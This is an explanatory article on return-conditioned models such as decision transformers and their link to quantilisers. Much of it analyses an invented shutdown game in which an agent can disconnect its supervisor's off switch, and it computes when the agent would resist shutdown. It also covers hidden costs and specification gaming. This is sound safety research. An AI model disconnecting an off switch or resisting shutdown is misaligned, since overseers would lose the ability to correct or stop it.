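# Why a model conditioned on high return can avoid rare actions that would raise expected reward

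## Using a predictive model to choose actions

Return conditioning is a way to get useful actions from a model that only predicts. A developer collects recordings of agents, labels each recording with the total reward the agent earned, and trains a model to predict the next action from the current situation and that total. The developer then enters a high total and carries out the action the model predicts. The prediction depends on both how well each action worked in the recordings and how often the agents took it. The model can therefore assign a low probability to an action the agents rarely took, even if taking it would raise the expected reward. This applies to both helpful and harmful actions, so the effect is neither good nor bad in itself.

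### Rewards, returns and policies

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. An episode is one complete run of an agent through its environment, such as a game of chess. At each step, the agent is in some situation (technically, a "state"), takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. The return is the total reward over the episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Its expected reward is the average return over a very large number of episodes.

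Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. In one common design the agent estimates, for every available action, the average return that would follow, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Past habits do not enter into the comparison. If an action appears once in a million recorded episodes and its estimate is the highest, the agent takes it every time. (Rarity does make the estimate less reliable, which is a separate problem.)

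A predictive model instead estimates which action an observer would see next. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that learns from the games of chess grandmasters to predict a grandmaster's move in any position. A program that plays the predicted moves has grandmaster strength, but it contains no estimate of the chance of winning. If grandmasters overlook a winning move, an accurate predictor will leave it out as well.

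The behaviour distribution is how often the recorded agents took each action in each situation. Plain imitation reproduces this distribution, including its faults. Return conditioning starts from the same distribution and shifts it towards the actions that were associated with high returns.

### Training and running a return-conditioned model

The idea took shape in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed using reward, which ordinary methods try to predict, as an input. The user gives a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and the network maps it to action probabilities. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

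*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) presented much the same method at the same time. Kumar, Peng and Levine argued that a mediocre episode, though a bad example of how to earn a high return, still shows how to earn a mediocre one. When the model takes the return as an input, every recorded episode therefore supplies correct actions for the return it achieved, and training doesn't require a teacher who knows the best action.

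Training is then ordinary supervised learning. Srivastava and colleagues' program picks a moment in a recorded episode and adds up the rewards from that moment to the end. It gives the network the situation, this sum and the number of steps remaining, then adjusts the network to make the action the agent took more probable. To run the trained network, the user enters a desired return and a desired number of steps. The program draws an action from the network's output probabilities, executes it, subtracts the reward from the desired return, reduces the number of steps by one, and repeats until the episode ends.

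A toy environment from Srivastava and colleagues shows how the command determines the action. In the starting state, one action gives 2 points and leads to a state whose only exit subtracts 1 point. The other action gives 1 point and ends the episode. If the user requests 2 points in one step, the first action matches. If the user requests 1 point in one step, the second action matches. If the user requests 1 point in two steps, the first action matches again, because the later loss brings the total down to 1. The model chooses actions to match the requested total, whether that total is high or low.

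Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to the transformer, the network architecture behind large language models. A decision transformer reads an episode as a sequence that gives, for each step, the return still to come, the situation, and the action. During training it learns to predict each action from the items before it. At run time the user sets a target return. After each action the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target and adds the new situation to the sequence, so if the user asked for 90 and the model has collected 30, the model is now conditioned on 60. According to Chen and colleagues, the method differs in practice from upside-down reinforcement learning mainly in its architecture and in how much of the past the model takes in. In the mathematics, that past can count as part of the situation.

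Descriptions of what such a model achieves have differed from the start. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that their method does not formally maximise expected return, though it can earn high returns in practice. The abstract of *Decision Transformer* says that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats that line as informal and asks what the method optimises if it does not recover optimal policies. Answering that question requires first working out the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would produce.

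### The formula for conditioning on success

Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ an action and $\beta(a \mid s)$ the behaviour distribution. The success event $G$ is the outcome the user conditions on. For a decision transformer, $G$ is an event such as "the return was exactly 90". $G$ could also be "the player won" or "the return was above 90". Schmidhuber described a separate training step for commands of this last kind.

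The quantity of interest is $P(a \mid s, G)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that the episode ended in success. By the definition of conditional probability, it equals the chance of seeing both the action and the success, divided by the chance of seeing the success at all:

$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{P(a \text{ and } G \mid s)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

For an episode to contain both, the agent must first take the action and success must then follow. The numerator is therefore $\beta(a \mid s)$ times $P(G \mid s, a)$, which gives

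$$P(a \mid s, G) = \beta(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the behaviour distribution as the prior. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it for a target return, and Russo derives it for a general success event. With enough recordings, one could get the same number by taking the episodes that passed through $s$ and ended in success, and calculating the fraction in which the agent took $a$ at $s$.

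The factor $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the action's probability in state $s$ before conditioning on return. If it is zero, the conditioned probability is also zero, however good the action is.

The factor $P(G \mid s, a)$ is how often success followed action $a$ in state $s$, which depends on how the recorded agents usually acted afterwards. Suppose a chess sacrifice wins only if the player then finds five precise moves, and the recorded players rarely found them. The sacrifice then has a low success probability in the formula, although a stronger player would win with it.

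The denominator $P(G \mid s)$ is the overall success rate from the situation, which is the average of the actions' success rates, weighted by their behaviour probabilities. It is the same for every action, so it does not affect their order.

This fraction is the lift, the factor by which conditioning raises or lowers an action's probability. It exceeds 1 only for actions that succeed more often than average. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the lift can't exceed 1 divided by the overall success rate. If half of all recorded episodes succeed, conditioning on success can at most double an action's probability, but if one in a thousand succeeds, it can in principle multiply that probability by a thousand. Raymond D likens the result to quantilisation, in which an agent samples from the best fraction of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best action.

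To compare two actions $a$ and $b$, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. The denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, G)}{P(b \mid s, G)} = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)}{\beta(b \mid s)} \times \frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s, b)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of success after $a$ divided by its probability after $b$. If the agents took $b$ fifty times as often as $a$, conditioning on success makes $a$ the more probable action only if success is more than fifty times as likely after $a$ as after $b$. A reward-maximising agent would choose $a$ at any ratio above 1, at least when the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

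A comment under Raymond D's post describes the gap between these two standards as the difference between what leads to winning and what winners do. Suppose 99% of recorded players slap a button on their first turn, and the button has a 1% chance of destroying whoever slaps it. Half of the survivors win, as do half of the players who leave the button alone. Slapping it is a mistake, but conditioning on a win favours leaving it alone by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. Among the winners, 98.99% slapped the button, so a perfect predictor conditioned on winning will slap it at that rate too.

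### An example with three actions

Russo illustrates one of his results with a behaviour distribution of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 over three actions. Suppose the episode ends after one action, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An action's expected reward is then its success rate. The success rates below are invented.

| Action | Behaviour probability | Success rate | Product of the two | Probability after conditioning | Lift |
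|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.196 | 0.628 | 1.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 2.88 |

The products add up to 0.312, the overall success rate, and dividing each product by that sum gives the probabilities after conditioning. Action C has by far the highest expected reward and also the largest lift, so conditioning does shift probability in the right direction. But C is still the least probable of the three actions, because it started at 2% and a lift of 2.88 raises that to only about 5.8%.

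The likelihood ratio of C to A is 0.90 divided by 0.40, or 2.25. The recorded agents took A 24.5 times as often as C, so the ratio would have to exceed 24.5 for C to become more probable than A after conditioning. Improving C alone cannot raise the ratio that far. Even if C always succeeded, its probability after conditioning would be only 6.4%. With C's success rate at 0.90, A's would have to fall below about 3.7%. If A and B never succeeded, every successful episode would contain C, so its probability after conditioning would be 1 no matter how rare it was.

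An agent that samples from the conditioned probabilities earns an expected reward of 0.366, which is more than the recorded agents' 0.312 but far less than the 0.90 from always choosing C. It chooses C about once in 17 visits to the situation. Schmidhuber also allows the program to take one of the most probable actions each time instead of sampling, and an agent that always takes the single most probable action would never choose C.

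### Perfect predictors and trained networks

All of these numbers are for a perfect predictor of the training data. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* uses a similar ideal, defining a predictor as a model whose operation is equivalent to a Bayesian update on its inputs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive their version of the formula by assuming infinite data, and most of Russo's results are also about exact conditioning.

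A trained network only approximates the formula. Srivastava and colleagues explain that approximation is necessary because, in a large environment, the recordings will often contain no episode with the exact situation, return and number of steps that the user has requested, so there is nothing to count. The network has to generalise from similar cases, and its errors may make a rare action more or less probable than the formula implies. If the user requests a return that no recorded episode reached, $P(G \mid s)$ in the data is zero and the formula is undefined. This is a realistic case, since one of Schmidhuber's suggestions is to request twice the highest return so far. The network will still output an action, but the action will depend on how the network extrapolates, which Bayes' rule applied to the recordings cannot determine.

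## The shutdown game: a rare action that helps a little

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues from an invented game in which the rare action is disconnecting an off switch. A "corrigible" agent does not resist being corrected or shut down. Raymond Douglas, a researcher who works on agency and optimisation, published the post as Raymond D on January 5, 2024.

Player 1 plays an Atari video game and tries to get a high score. Player 2 is a supervisor who presses a shutdown button in 1% of games, which sets Player 1's reward to 0 and stops Player 1 from acting. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time. Disconnecting it doesn't lower the score, because Player 1 can still make an ordinary move on the same turn.

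An agent that maximises expected reward disconnects the button as soon as it can. If an uninterrupted game averages 1,000 points, a player who disconnects the button can expect 1,000 points, compared with 990 for one who leaves it alone. The gain is small, but disconnecting carries no penalty, so the maximiser does it every time.

A decision transformer may instead leave the button connected. Suppose that in its training games the supervisor rarely pressed the button and players rarely disconnected it. Even the best-scoring players then rarely disconnected it, because their scores came from good play. An accurate model of successful players therefore gives disconnection a low probability. It can still learn to play the Atari game well, since the recordings contain plenty of scoring moves. The post's conclusion, which Raymond D calls modest, is that a model can learn to score well without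 learning to resist shutdown.

The post reports no experiment. According to the post, the result depends entirely on the training data and would probably fail if the supervisor needed two successive actions to shut the player down.

### The arithmetic of the game

The post gives the 1% shutdown rate but not the share of players who disconnect. Suppose that share is 0.1%, that players choose once at the start, and that success means the supervisor did not shut the game down. In a million recorded games, 1,000 players disconnect and all of them succeed. Of the other 999,000 players, 99% succeed, or 989,010. Players who disconnected make up 1,000 of the 990,010 successes, so conditioning on success raises the probability of disconnecting from 0.1% to 0.101%.

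Asking for a high score does not change this result. Let $p$ be the chance that an uninterrupted game beats the target score. The player beats the target with probability $p$ after disconnecting the button and $0.99p$ after leaving it alone, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01 whether the target is the top half of recorded scores or the top thousandth. This assumes that the supervisor's presses are unrelated to how the player plays, which Raymond D acknowledged in the comments.

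The result changes with the shutdown rate. In the table, the share of recorded players who disconnect stays at 0.1%, and survival again counts as success.

| Shutdown rate if the button stays connected | Likelihood ratio | Probability of disconnecting after conditioning | Success rate of the conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.101% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
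| 99% | 100 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 100% | no upper limit | 100% | 100% |

A maximiser would disconnect and succeed every time in all six rows. The conditioned agent nearly matches that success rate at both ends of the table. At a 1% shutdown rate it almost never disconnects, but it is rarely shut down. At 100% every recorded success involved disconnecting, so the agent always disconnects. It does worst in between, where shutdown is likely but a few players escaped it by luck. With these numbers its success rate is lowest, at about 6%, when the shutdown rate is near 97%.

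A rare action therefore stays unlikely only when the likelihood ratio is small compared with the odds against the action in the data, which are 999 to 1 here. A ratio of 1.01 leaves the probability of disconnecting almost unchanged, a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 91, and a ratio above 999 makes disconnecting more likely than not.

The 0.1% is an assumption about who played the recorded games. A commenter on the post asks where such recordings would come from. If another reinforcement learning algorithm produced them, that algorithm may already have learned to disconnect the button. If 99% of the recorded players disconnected it, conditioning would raise the figure to 99.01%, and the model would resist shutdown because the players it learned from did. The commenter adds that if the players started out acting at random, repeated filtering and retraining would gradually make disconnection common.

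### Rare threats and bottlenecks

Another commenter agreed that the model would be unlikely to disconnect the button in the game as stated, but expected a different result in other versions. In summary, the commenter wrote that decision transformers will rarely deal with rare threats but can learn to deal with rare bottlenecks. A rare threat is a danger that most players never meet, so most succeed without guarding against it. A rare bottleneck is a step that few players take but that nearly every success requires.

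A rare action can be part of a bottleneck for one target score and hardly matter for another. Suppose an Atari game has a locked door that one player in a thousand opens, which makes opening it as rare as disconnecting the button was. Nobody has scored above 10,000 points without opening the door. If the user asks for more than 10,000 points, every matching episode includes opening the door, so an exact predictor opens it with probability 1. Players reach 2,000 points about equally often whether or not they open the door, so if the user asks for 2,000, the model opens it about once in a thousand games.

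One of the commenter's variants gives the supervisor some chance of pressing the button at every time step, so the total risk over the rest of the game matters. If 1,000 small risks add up to a 1% chance of shutdown, the numbers are the same as before. If the chance is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, a player who leaves the button connected survives with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Disconnecting it at the start then has a likelihood ratio of about 23,000. If 0.1% of recorded players did so and the rest never disconnected it, conditioning on survival raises the probability of disconnecting to about 96%.

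The commenter also argued that disconnecting could become fairly likely even if it never appeared in the recordings, provided that success was very unlikely without it. This is impossible under the formula, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero. But a trained network might still disconnect by generalising, especially if the user asks for a score that no recorded player reached. The commenter expected users to make such requests, and some of the requested outcomes to more or less require resisting shutdown.

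Raymond D, in *All of Raymond D's Comments + Replies*, said he was unsure how models would generalise in such cases and thought the question was partly empirical. His intuition was that a model might represent that an action leads to a good outcome and still not take it, because its choice also depends on the action's prior probability.

### Many chances to disconnect

The calculation above assumes the player has one chance to disconnect, but the rules allow it on any turn. Raymond D conceded that a chance of disconnecting at every time step adds up. If the model disconnects with probability 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, it does so at some point in 63% of games.

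This apparent problem for the argument comes from a change in the data. Recorded players who disconnected at that rate would also have done so in 63% of their games, so the action was rare per step but common per game. With a total shutdown risk of 1%, conditioning on high return raises that share from 63.2% to at most 63.5%. If only 0.1% of recorded games contained a disconnection, the rate per step would be about one in a million, and an exact predictor would again disconnect in about 0.1% of games.

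A trained network is less reassuring, because it would have to estimate that one-in-a-million probability accurately. If it output one in 10,000 at every step instead, the error would be too small to notice at a single step, but the agent would disconnect in about 9.5% of games, almost a hundred times as many as with the correct probability.

Raymond D proposed lowering the sampling temperature, which makes sampling favour the most probable actions more strongly. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales them all to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. A 0.1% chance of disconnecting at each step becomes about one in a million, so over 1,000 steps the agent disconnects in about 0.1% of games instead of 63%.

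He expected this to do little harm to the model's performance elsewhere. That is plausible where the best moves are also common, but a lower temperature suppresses every improbable action, including useful ones. At a 99% shutdown rate, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the probability of disconnecting from 9.1% to 1.0%, and the agent's success rate falls from 10% to about 2%. If conditioning has already made disconnecting the most probable action, a lower temperature makes it even more probable. In the variant with a 1% risk at every step, the probability rises from 96% to 99.8%.

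### Plans that take several moves

In his reply about repeated chances, Raymond D also wrote that decision transformers do not really have strategies, because they choose from moment to moment and may be systematically wrong about what they will do later. The commenter largely agreed but added that earlier moves in an episode can reveal which strategy the player is following.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) develops the point with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always gives a reward of 1. Starting with a heart gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever the player chooses next. Every other sequence gives no reward. The best plan is to choose diamonds in every round.

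Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Those who started with a diamond succeeded 25% of the time, because they had to choose two more diamonds, while those who started with a heart succeeded 50% of the time. A predictor conditioned on success therefore starts with a diamond with probability 1/3 and a heart with probability 2/3. If it starts with a diamond, it always chooses two more, since no other continuation succeeds. Its first choice reflects how the random players would have continued, but it continues much better than they did. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

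Half of the recorded players made the first diamond move, so it was not rare. Conditioning lowered its probability because those players usually wasted it. Conditioning can likewise favor disconnecting a button less if recorded players often start but don't finish. Suppose that disconnecting takes three moves and that only a tenth of the recorded players who made the first move finished. The first move then raises the survival rate from 99% to 99.1%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.001 instead of 1.01, although an agent certain to finish would remove the whole risk.

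In an early 2026 comment on the post *On Goal-Models*, Douglas still held that decision transformers can make decent agents but do not reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the outcome the user conditioned on. He wrote that implicit predictions about later actions heavily shape what they do.

### When shutdown takes two presses

The post names the case of two successive actions as one in which its argument would probably break, but does not work it out. Suppose the supervisor has to press the button twice, and the player can see the first press and respond. After a first press, 5% of recorded players disconnect the button. If a player does not, the second press follows with probability 0.9 and ends the game. (These numbers are invented.)

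For example, among 1,000 recorded games that have reached a first press, the player disconnects the button in 50 and survives in all 50. In the other 950, the player leaves the button connected, and 95 survive because the second press never comes. Players who disconnected account for 50 of the 145 survivors, so conditioning on survival raises the probability of disconnecting from 5% to about 34%.

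The likelihood ratio is now 10, up from 1.01 in the one-press game, because the probability of danger has risen from 1% to 90%. The prior probability has risen from 0.1% to 5%, because more players react once they see that a shutdown is under way. Neither change alone would have had this effect. With a ratio of 10 and the old prior of 0.1%, the conditioned probability would be about 1%. With a prior of 5% and the old ratio of 1.01, it would be about 5.05%.

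The model can respond to both changes because it reapplies the formula in each new situation, which is also how Douglas and colleagues define the conditioned policy. The calculation directly uses how often players disconnected after a first press, not how often they disconnected across all the recordings.

The two frequencies can be very different. If a first press occurs in 1.2% of recorded games and nobody disconnects before it, the overall shutdown rate is still about 1%, and only 0.06% of games contain a disconnection. Across all games, disconnecting is then even rarer than in the one-press game, yet the conditioned agent disconnects in about a third of the games in which the supervisor starts a shutdown. The supervisor completes 85.5% of the shutdowns it starts against recorded players, but only 59% against the conditioned agent.

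The agent would disconnect more often if the supervisor were more likely to follow with a second press. If that probability were 0.99, the likelihood ratio would be 100 and the agent would disconnect 84% of the time.

In the one-press game the player never faces this choice, because the shutdown comes without warning. Requiring a second press gives the player time to act between the warning and the end of the game. A message announcing a shutdown in ten seconds would do the same, provided that the message is part of the model's input and that some recorded players responded to it by disconnecting. If the model's input did not show the first press, the model could not distinguish the moments after it from ordinary play, and it would disconnect about as rarely as recorded players did in situations that looked the same.

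## Quantilisers: sampling from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

Raymond D likened return conditioning to quantilisation, and in some environments the two procedures give exactly the same result. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. She was concerned with agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. The paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

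A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions that its designers consider safe on the whole, such as how often human traders use each strategy. It ranks the actions by expected utility (the average value of the outcome, as measured by the stated goal), keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples from that part in the original proportions. With $q = 0.1$, it picks at random from the best 10% of what human traders would do. With $q = 1$, it imitates them, and as $q$ approaches zero, it behaves more and more like an agent that always takes the best action in the base distribution.

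### Ten trading strategies

The table uses invented figures for ten strategies, ranked by expected profit.

| Strategy | Expected profit | Base probability | Probability with q = 0.1 | Probability with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.080 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
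| 7 | 8 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

Strategies 1 to 3 make up exactly 10% of what the traders do, so a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ multiplies their probabilities by 10 and drops the other strategies. With $q = 0.01$, it keeps all of strategy 1, which makes up a tenth of the top 1%, and just enough of strategy 2 to fill the remainder.

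Now suppose that strategy 1 causes a crash that does 1,000 worth of damage, which the profit figures leave out.

| Agent | Expected profit | Expected damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders | 10.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 32.6 | 10 | 22.6 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 46.0 | 100 | −54.0 |
| Maximiser | 100.0 | 1,000 | −900.0 |

A moderate $q$ does better here than either imitation or maximisation. But profit keeps rising as $q$ falls, so a designer who sees only the profit column has no reason to stop at 0.1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls quantilisation risky because lowering $q$ appears to improve performance while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

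### Taylor's theorems

The damage in the second table grows in step with $1/q$, and Taylor proved that it can't grow faster. Let $\beta(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's probability of taking it. By construction, $Q(a)$ is never more than $\beta(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be any cost that is zero or positive for every action. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\beta(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,c(a)$$

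The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the last sum is the base distribution's. A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know what the cost is, as long as they believe it is small on average when people act as they usually do.

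Taylor also proved that no other agent does better under this kind of guarantee. The proof assumes that the designers know only that the cost is never negative, and that they want the limit of $1/q$ to hold whatever the cost turns out to be. An agent that gave some action $a$ a probability above $\beta(a)/q$ would break the limit if the entire cost came from that action, so each action's probability must stay at or below $\beta(a)/q$. A quantiliser gets the highest expected utility within that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

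Designers who know more about the cost may be able to do better. If they knew that strategy 1 caused the crash, they could forbid it and choose strategy 2 every time.

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative also matters. Carey (2019) examines it in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, a study of agents that score well on their stated goal by doing something their designer did not want. He splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. He assumes that human demonstrators lose at most $k$ of implicit reward on average. If implicit reward is never positive, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$. In the trading example $k$ is 1, so the guarantee at $q = 0.1$ is 32.6 minus 10, which equals the 22.6 in the table.

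The guarantee disappears if implicit reward has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Some ordinary actions might then do enormous unseen good and others enormous unseen harm, with the two nearly cancelling out in the demonstrators' average. A quantiliser could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey shows that only exact imitation has a guarantee in this case. If implicit losses have a limit but implicit gains don't, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee, and quantilising gives a weaker one.

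### The same cap for return conditioning

Conditioning on success obeys a matching limit in each situation. Let $q$ now stand for $P(G \mid s)$, the fraction of recorded episodes through situation $s$ that ended in success. The limit on lift from the first section then takes this form:

$$P(a \mid s, G) = \beta(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\beta(a \mid s)}{q}$$

The same cap applies to a quantiliser that uses the behaviour distribution as its base. The cost theorem follows in the same way, so conditioning multiplies the expected value of any non-negative cost of choosing an action in $s$ by at most $1/q$. An action's probability reaches the cap only if the action always leads to success.

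Conditioning and quantilising give the same result when the environment is deterministic and success means a return in the top fraction $q$ of the recordings. A complete sequence of actions then fixes the return, so each sequence either always succeeds or always fails. Conditioning removes the sequences that fail and multiplies the probability of the others by $1/q$, as does a quantiliser that chooses among whole sequences. If the profits in the trading example were certain, conditioning on a profit of at least 30 would give strategies 1 to 3 probabilities of 1%, 19% and 80%.

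*Scalable Soft Optimization*, a research proposal by Benjamin Kolb, sets out this equivalence and describes return thresholds as a slightly restrictive form of quantilisation. A threshold must include or exclude all sequences with the same return. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ in the table keeps only part of strategy 2, so no profit threshold can reproduce it.

A return-conditioned model chooses one action at a time, but in a deterministic environment this still quantilises the whole episode. Suppose 10% of recorded episodes succeed. One opening move leads to a position from which 40% succeed, so conditioning on success multiplies that move's probability by 4. From there, one next move always leads to success, and conditioning multiplies its probability by 2.5. The product is 10, which is $1/q$ for the episode. Each factor is the success rate after a move divided by the rate before it.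 The rate after one move is also the rate before the next, so the intermediate rates cancel.

An agent that quantilised each move separately with $q = 0.1$ could make the same pair of moves 100 times as likely, and a sequence of ten moves ten billion times as likely. MIRI's post lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses that Taylor identified. Conditioning on the return of the whole episode avoids this problem if nothing in the environment is random.

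### Ranking by results instead of expectations

Chance affects quantilising and conditioning on high return differently, even when the agent makes a single choice. A quantiliser ranks actions by their average result, while conditioning counts the episodes that succeeded, including those that succeeded by luck.

In the first section's example, actions A, B and C have behaviour probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and success rates of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.90, so the overall success rate is 0.312. The table compares conditioning on success with a quantiliser that has the same $q$.

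| Agent | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded agents | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.312 |
| Conditioned on success | 62.8% | 31.4% | 5.8% | 0.366 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.312 | 93.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 0.432 |

The quantiliser drops B because B has the lowest expected reward. Conditioning keeps B at 31.4% because B is common and a fifth of the episodes with it succeeded. The two agents give C almost the same probability. The cap of 6.4% applies to both, so C, the best action, stays rare even for an ideal quantiliser given C's exact success rate.

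The same distinction arises in cross-entropy optimisation, a search method that repeatedly scores a sample of candidate solutions and refocuses on the highest-scoring fraction. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that when scores are noisy, this procedure favours solutions whose better scores are high, rather than those with the highest expected score. It can therefore favour erratic solutions with a poor average.

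### Why the cap does not extend to a whole episode

In a random environment, conditioning can raise the frequency of an action across episodes by much more than the overall success rate would suggest. For example, suppose that in the two-press version of the shutdown game, the supervisor makes a first press in 1% of episodes. As before, 5% of recorded players then disconnect the button and survive, and a tenth of the others survive anyway, so the survival rate after a first press is 14.5%. The survival rate over all episodes is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.145$, or about 0.991.

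The conditioned model stays within a quantiliser's cap for the choice it faces after a first press, but not for whole episodes. After a first press the success rate is 0.145, so the cap on how much more common an action can become is 1/0.145, or about 6.9 times. The share of episodes in which the player disconnects the button rises by about that factor, from 0.05% to 0.345%. For a quantiliser over whole episodes, $q$ would be 0.991, and no kind of episode could become more than about 0.9% more common.

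The difference arises because conditioning changes the player's behaviour but not the supervisor's. Only about 0.15% of the recorded successes contain a first press, since most games with one ended in shutdown. A recorded success picked at random would contain a disconnection about 0.0504% of the time, well within the whole-episode limit. But in a new game the supervisor still makes a first press 1% of the time, and the model then responds as the player did in the few successes that contain one.

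The cancellation in the deterministic case also does not hold here. A first press cuts the chance of success from 0.991 to 0.145 without any action by the player, and the next action's lift is measured from the lower figure. The overall success rate therefore puts no useful limit on the total lift. Suppose that after a first press only one player in a thousand disconnected the button, and none of the others survived. The overall success rate would still be about 0.99, but conditioning would make disconnection after a first press certain, a thousandfold increase. If an episode contained several such emergencies, the increases could multiply.

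The same mechanism can make a model take rare helpful actions. Suppose almost every recorded journey was uneventful, but a few drivers avoided a crash by steering onto the verge, while nearly all the others in that position crashed. A model conditioned on arriving safely will also steer onto the verge in the same situation.

Taylor's original formulation avoids the problem by ranking entire policies by expected utility, which already accounts for chance events. According to Kolb, this appears infeasible for an agent that has to break its policy into separate choices of action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a solution under stronger assumptions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the probability of what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The post treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty within the reward, so that costs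 add up over time, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the right policy. Unless the description of each situation records earlier actions, this approach leaves out harm that arises only from a combination of actions, such as a thousand small, individually harmless trades that together move the market.

### Three ways to ask for a high return

A user can also lose control of $q$ by how they phrase the request. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks distinguishes three ways to condition a model on high reward. He discusses decision transformers and similar models, including ones that continue to train on their own episodes.

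The user can set the target as a fixed return, such as 100. Marks compares an agent with a fixed target to a satisficer, which settles for any result that is good enough. The agent's caution depends on how often the recorded agents reached the target. If the trading profits are certain, a request for exactly 30 selects strategy 3, which the traders used 8% of the time. A request for exactly 100 selects strategy 1, which they used once in a thousand trades, and the agent behaves like a maximiser. The user can't tell from the target alone that $q$ has fallen to 0.001.

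Asking for an exact return also makes $q$ smaller than asking for at least that return. If recorded returns were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 100, "at least 90" would match about 11% of episodes and cap an action's lift at about 9, while "exactly 90" would match about 1% and cap it at 101.

During an episode, $q$ can shrink further. Suppose 10% of recorded players reached 90 points, but only one in a thousand of those who lost their first life did. When the agent loses its first life, the highest possible lift rises from 10 to 1,000, so the agent can depart much further from ordinary play even though the user has not changed the request.

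Marks prefers to set the target return at a percentile of the returns observed so far, such as the 95th, and to raise it as the agent's returns improve. He calls this an implementation of a quantiliser. His post describes conditioning on the return at that percentile, which would select only a narrow band of episodes. In a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he describes conditioning on a return in the top 5%, which matches Taylor's definition in a deterministic environment. This fixes $q$ at 5% when the episode begins, but bad luck can still reduce it later. If the user recalculated the percentile in every situation, each choice would have a cap of 20, but the caps could multiply to about ten trillion over ten choices.

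The remaining way is to weight each outcome by an exponential function of its reward. Marks considers this much more aggressive and is more nervous about its safety, because an action with a very high reward can become probable even if it was rare in the data. In the trading example, multiplying each base probability by $e^{\text{profit}/10}$ and rescaling raises the probability of strategy 1 from 0.1% to about 81%. If its profit were 200 instead of 100, its probability would exceed 99.99%. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would give strategy 1 a probability of 1% in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the profits. An enormous error in the estimated profit of one rare strategy therefore does limited damage to a quantiliser, but can make an agent that uses exponential weights choose that strategy almost every time.

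### Carey's experiments

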